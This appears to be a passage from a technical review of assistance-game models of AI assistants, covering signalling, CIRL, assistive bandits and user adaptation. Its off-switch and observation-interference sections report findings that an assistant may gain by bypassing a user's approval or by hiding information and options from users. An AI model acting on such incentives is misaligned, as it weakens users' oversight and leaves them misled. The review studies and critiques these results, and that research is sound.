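If b is 0.2, this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and spoils the shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted the mixed shape. So whenever b is below one third, the person cannot get what they want, even if they never make a mistake.

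The alternative is a robot that assumes the person chooses actions with the robot's response in mind. It reasons that someone who wanted the mixed shape would put a block on top to leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the side shape. It reaches the same conclusion whether b is 0.2 or 0.01. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this approach gives the best possible result in a class of tasks they call action-separable.

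The class is narrow because each goal must have a different best signalling action, and signalling must have no downside for the person. The result holds in the limit of a perfectly rational person, and the true goal has to be on the robot's list. The evidence so far is proofs and calculations for the block example, with no human participants. "Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the robot to any goal on the list, which wouldn't help with Carey's sign error.

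The robot also assumes that the person is signalling, an assumption that Milli and Dragan found risky. With b at 0.2 and a person who is building without signalling, the signal-reading robot ends up with the wrong shape 40% of the time, and the ordinary robot 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control whether or not its model is accurate. This is a fair point for someone who uses the robot often enough to learn how it responds, but a first-time user might be better off with the ordinary one.

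### When the two see different things

All these cases assume that the person can judge the action once the assistant proposes it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

The main example is an assistant with code that deletes files. The code is compatible with either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the user knows which version is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code is compatible with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

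| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. Old code at worst fails harmlessly, whereas new code can crash the computer. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

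Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Telling the person more can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, letting the user see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, and the assistant starts running one kind of code without asking. In other cases, adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

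Avoiding shutdown isn't obviously bad if it raises the user's own payoff. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so avoiding shutdown to maximise it could still be a concern. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model has a single round, and asking carries no penalty.

The best remedy in the file example is for the assistant to tell the user which code it has. The user can then approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, and the assistant defers every time. Garber and colleagues prove that full deference is always optimal when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. This is easy when the assistant has observed one fact about a piece of code, but much harder when it has taken thousands of steps and the user has a minute to read the summary.

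## When is a single-agent model with hidden parameters not enough?

After one misleading summary, a user will probably read the next one more suspiciously. Most of the user models so far can't represent this change because they fix the person's way of acting in advance, whether they treat the person as part of the environment or give them hidden parameters. The person may react to what the assistant does in a particular state, but P(a | s, θ) stays the same when the designer replaces a cautious assistant with a bold one.

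People adapt to the assistant they have. They teach it, test it on something unimportant before they trust it, and work around its faults. They may also change their minds about what they want after seeing what it can do. Gori and colleagues note that single-agent models can't represent this kind of strategic adaptation, because these models assume the user's policy is known or at least stays the same.

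The newsletter assistant shows how this can go wrong. Readers opened 90% of their newsletters and clearers opened 10%, so when someone left an issue unopened, the assistant archived the next one and averaged +8. Now suppose readers notice that a pinned newsletter shows a preview, and start opening only half of their newsletters. Among people who leave an issue unopened, the share who want newsletters archived falls from 90% to 64%, and the average from archiving falls to +2.9. The assistant's pinning caused this change, but its model doesn't include any effect of pinning on how often readers open newsletters.

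### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second decision maker. In its assistance game, the person and the assistant both choose actions and receive the same reward, R(s, a, a′; θ), but only the person knows θ. Both know the prior probability of each θ, and both see the state and each other's actions.

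When the person and the assistant share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even if the designer adds neither as a goal. The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues cannot represent teaching because it treats the person as part of the environment.

A solution is a pair of policies that earns the most reward on average. Finding one is NEXP-complete in general when two cooperating players each see different things, so no fast method always works. But in an assistance game, θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the game to a POMDP with one decision maker.

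The trick is to imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ, the person's goal. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rule that lists what to do for every possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for their own θ. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), where s is the state of the task, so a task with 100 states and 5 possible goals has 500 hidden states. The assistant can act optimally knowing only the current state and its belief about θ.

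With 4 actions and 5 goals, the coordinator has 4⁵ = 1,024 rules to choose from, and with 20 goals it has over a trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already has all the information. Its method also works for people who aren't perfectly rational.

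In both versions, the assistant still has to know the person's strategy to update its belief after an action. In the block-stacking example, a block at the side was weak evidence if the person was simply building, but conclusive if they were signalling. The coordinator avoids this problem by choosing the strategy for both the person and the assistant, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming a person in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

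### One paperclip and one staple

One example of teaching uses office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Someone with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more. Alone, they would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples.

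| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each loses 0.02 on the person's own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, someone who leans towards staples should make one of each whenever

1 + 50 > 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ)

which means whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. A person acting alone would have a reason to consider one of each only at exactly 0.5. The teaching works even on a robot that doesn't expect it, since a robot that takes the demonstration at face value also responds by making 50 of each.

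The people who benefit from teaching are those with weak preferences. Averaged over every possible θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people prefer one item strongly enough for the plain demonstration to convey their preference.

Teaching matters more when the robot has more to learn. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to continue alone from a random position. A demonstrator who only collected reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. One who planned to teach also visited the second-best area. Over 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations. The researchers conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Still, mistaking ordinary behaviour for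 teaching does harm, as the email example from Milli and Dragan showed.

### People who don't yet know what they like

An assistance game assumes that the person knows θ from the start, but someone trying out restaurants in a new city is still learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study how to help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. In each round, the person asks for an option, the assistant provides either that option or a different one, and only the person finds out how good it was.

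It is easy to help a person who already knows their tastes but sometimes asks for the wrong thing. The assistant can provide whatever they have asked for most often, and its total number of mistakes stays bounded however long they interact.

The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning which option is better. Suppose a familiar restaurant is good 50% of the time and a new one 80% of the time. The person tries the new one, has a bad meal and never asks for it again. The assistant then sees only requests for the familiar restaurant and keeps ordering from it. This happens at least one time in five, and each later order is then 30 percentage points less likely to be good. Choice noise doesn't describe the mistake well, because one unlucky meal determines every later choice.

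An assistant that knows the person is learning can occasionally order from the new restaurant again. Chan and colleagues prove that if it does this less and less often, and otherwise provides the most requested option, the average loss shrinks to zero. The result requires only that the person ask most often for whichever option has been best so far.

They also trained assistants with simulated people who chose between four options over 50 rounds and earned one point for each success. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistant.

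| How the person chooses | Assistant assumes the right strategy | Assistant assumes they already know their tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
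| Close to optimal | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four cases out of five, an assistant that treated learners as people who know what they want did worse than not helping. (The small loss in the last row's middle column comes from imperfect training, since an assistant can always follow instructions.) Assuming the wrong kind of learner could also do harm. Learners in the top row gained only when the assistant had exactly the right model of them.

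The second row is the most surprising. People who switch after every failure learn poorly, because they abandon the best option whenever it fails. But each request they make shows whether the last round succeeded, so the assistant can learn which option is best. With its help, these people ended up 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner working alone. So a person who learns badly but predictably can be easier to help than one who learns well.

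In a variant where the assistant had to choose between acting and letting the person act, it first tried options on the person's behalf, then watched which one they settled on, and then kept choosing it. It skipped the first step if it assumed the person already knew what they preferred. None of this has been tested on real people, whose learning strategies are unlikely to match any row of the table exactly.

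### People who come round to the assistant's plan

People may also give up their own plan for the assistant's. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) summarises several experiments on this. Their model has a hidden parameter, α, for a person's adaptability. In an example from *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot try to turn a table in opposite directions. A person with α = 1 switches to the robot's direction, and a person with α = 0 never does. The model also assumes that people consider only the few most recent steps.

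The robot can infer α by disagreeing with the human and observing whether they switch. If α is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 at first, one refusal to switch lowers the probability that α is 0.9 to 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%.

In one study, people used a joystick to send a robot arm to one of two bottles. The person preferred the left bottle, but the robot had a reason to take the right one first. It first moved straight ahead, between the two. If the person kept pushing left, it went left. If they began to follow its movement, it guided them to the right. Teams did better this way than when the robot always adapted to the person, and people trusted the two versions about equally. Teams did best when the robot ignored the joystick, but people trusted that version less.

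"Best" here means reaching the bottle the researchers had designated as better. If the robot is wrong about which bottle is better, the people most willing to adapt get the worst results. In a related model, people may replace their own reward function with the robot's, which raises the problem of influence on preferences discussed earlier.

A single-agent POMDP can still model both the learner and the adaptable person, because their behaviour changes by a fixed rule. The designer can put that rule in the user model and the unknowns in the hidden state. This stops working when people respond to the assistant's policy itself. Someone who realises that the arm gives way after two refusals can refuse twice on purpose, and the assistant then can't learn from those refusals how adaptable they are.

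### Hiding things for the user's benefit

Treating the person as a second player also raises the question of whether an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants would ever hide information from them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They define interference as an action that shows the user less than another action with otherwise identical effects.

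Often the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the user sees. In one example, it installs a program on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without logs, the user's best choice is not to run the experiment, which yields 0. If the assistant turns on logging first, the user runs the experiment only when it will succeed and averages 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures, unlike one trained on ratings from people who can't see them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing the user doesn't and the user also plays optimally.

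Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which an assistant may hide information from the user. In one, the assistant knows something it can't tell the user. Suppose a user is choosing from a list of software versions and only the assistant knows which are compatible. The assistant can help by deleting the incompatible ones from the list. If it can send messages, it doesn't need to delete anything, although Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

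Another incentive arises when the assistant wants to learn the user's preferences. A user's choice between two similar computers doesn't show whether they would prefer a completely different type. The assistant can find out by making one of the two look like that type, and use the answer in later decisions. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling any of this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But few users would know the policy, and the rest would be misled. Asking would be better, and giving the user a way to state preferences removes the incentive.

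The remaining situation depends on how people make mistakes. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. With only the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4. The table compares the manual and the summary under four user models. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic.

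| User model | Average with the manual | Average with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes mistakes | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Picks the wrong setting 10% of the time | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |

With β = 1, a user who learns that only 1 unit is at stake picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. A user who has seen the summary thinks that 4 units are at stake and errs 2% of the time, so hiding the values helps. With β = 0.1, the summary does more harm than good, because users who don't know that 7 units are at stake make more mistakes. With a flat slip rate, hiding the values makes no difference. The case for withholding the manual depends on the exact form of choice noise, which designers often pick for convenience.

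Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing between five products, where the assistant could hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more private information it had, the more useful hiding became. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for the user.

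### What the two-agent view requires

If the assistant has private information too, the reduction to a small POMDP no longer applies and the general problem is again NEXP-hard.

Solving a game may leave several equally good solutions. Suppose a user who can press only two buttons wants to tell the assistant which of two files to open. The left button could mean the first file or the second, and either code works if both players use it. If they use different codes, the assistant opens the wrong file every time. A person and an assistant who have never met cannot tell from the rules alone which code the other will use.

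The newest theoretical results, from July 2026, are about learning to coordinate over many rounds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the person has a new hidden parameter θ each round and acts, and the assistant responds. It gives fast algorithms for both players and compares their total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that standard grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows only as √T.

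The button example helps explain the 63%. Someone has to choose which assistant action each button triggers so that the buttons cover as many of the person's needs as possible. Each extra button adds less than the one before, and a fast algorithm can guarantee 63% of the best result for problems of this kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee more in their game unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

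The person's algorithm computes a good joint plan from past preferences and changes it rarely. The assistant's algorithm learns separately which response gives the highest reward for each action the person might take, and keeps adjusting when the person's plan changes.

These guarantees are an advance because earlier methods for solving assistance games had no proof that both players would learn to play well. But the bound is loose. If each player has ten actions and the unstated constant in the formula is 1, the bound is uninformative until more than 100 trillion rounds have passed. The algorithms may do much better in practice.

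The assumptions are a bigger obstacle. The person has to run the prescribed algorithm, and the assistant has to observe the reward after every round. The sequence of preferences can vary in any way, but it must be fixed before play starts. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier play, the guarantee fails. With ten possible preferences and nine signals, the adversary can hold the learners to 50% accuracy, even though the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would be right at least 90% of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover someone whose tastes shift with what the assistant shows them, even if that person isn't adversarial.

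### When a fixed user model is good enough

A fixed user model is enough for many assistants. It is reasonable when the interaction is too short for people to work out what the assistant is doing, when they act from settled habits, and when the assistant has little effect on what they want or how they behave. Map navigation with BIGnav and house building with the Minecraft assistant both came close to meeting these conditions.

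People can adapt to an assistant even in a short session, as some did in the robot-arm experiments when they relied on the arm's help while steering. An email assistant's users have months to change their habits, so a model fitted before launch is likely to go out of date.

A designer can check for this by comparing the model's predictions with what people do once they have the assistant, and can then refit the model and retrain the assistant. Each round still uses a single-agent model. In the newsletter example, suppose a reliable answer to a question is worth 7 after subtracting the interruption. The old model values archiving an unopened newsletter at 8, so the assistant doesn't ask. The refitted model values it at 2.9, so the assistant asks. Refitting may never converge if people keep adjusting to each new version of the assistant, and in that case the designer has to model how they adjust.
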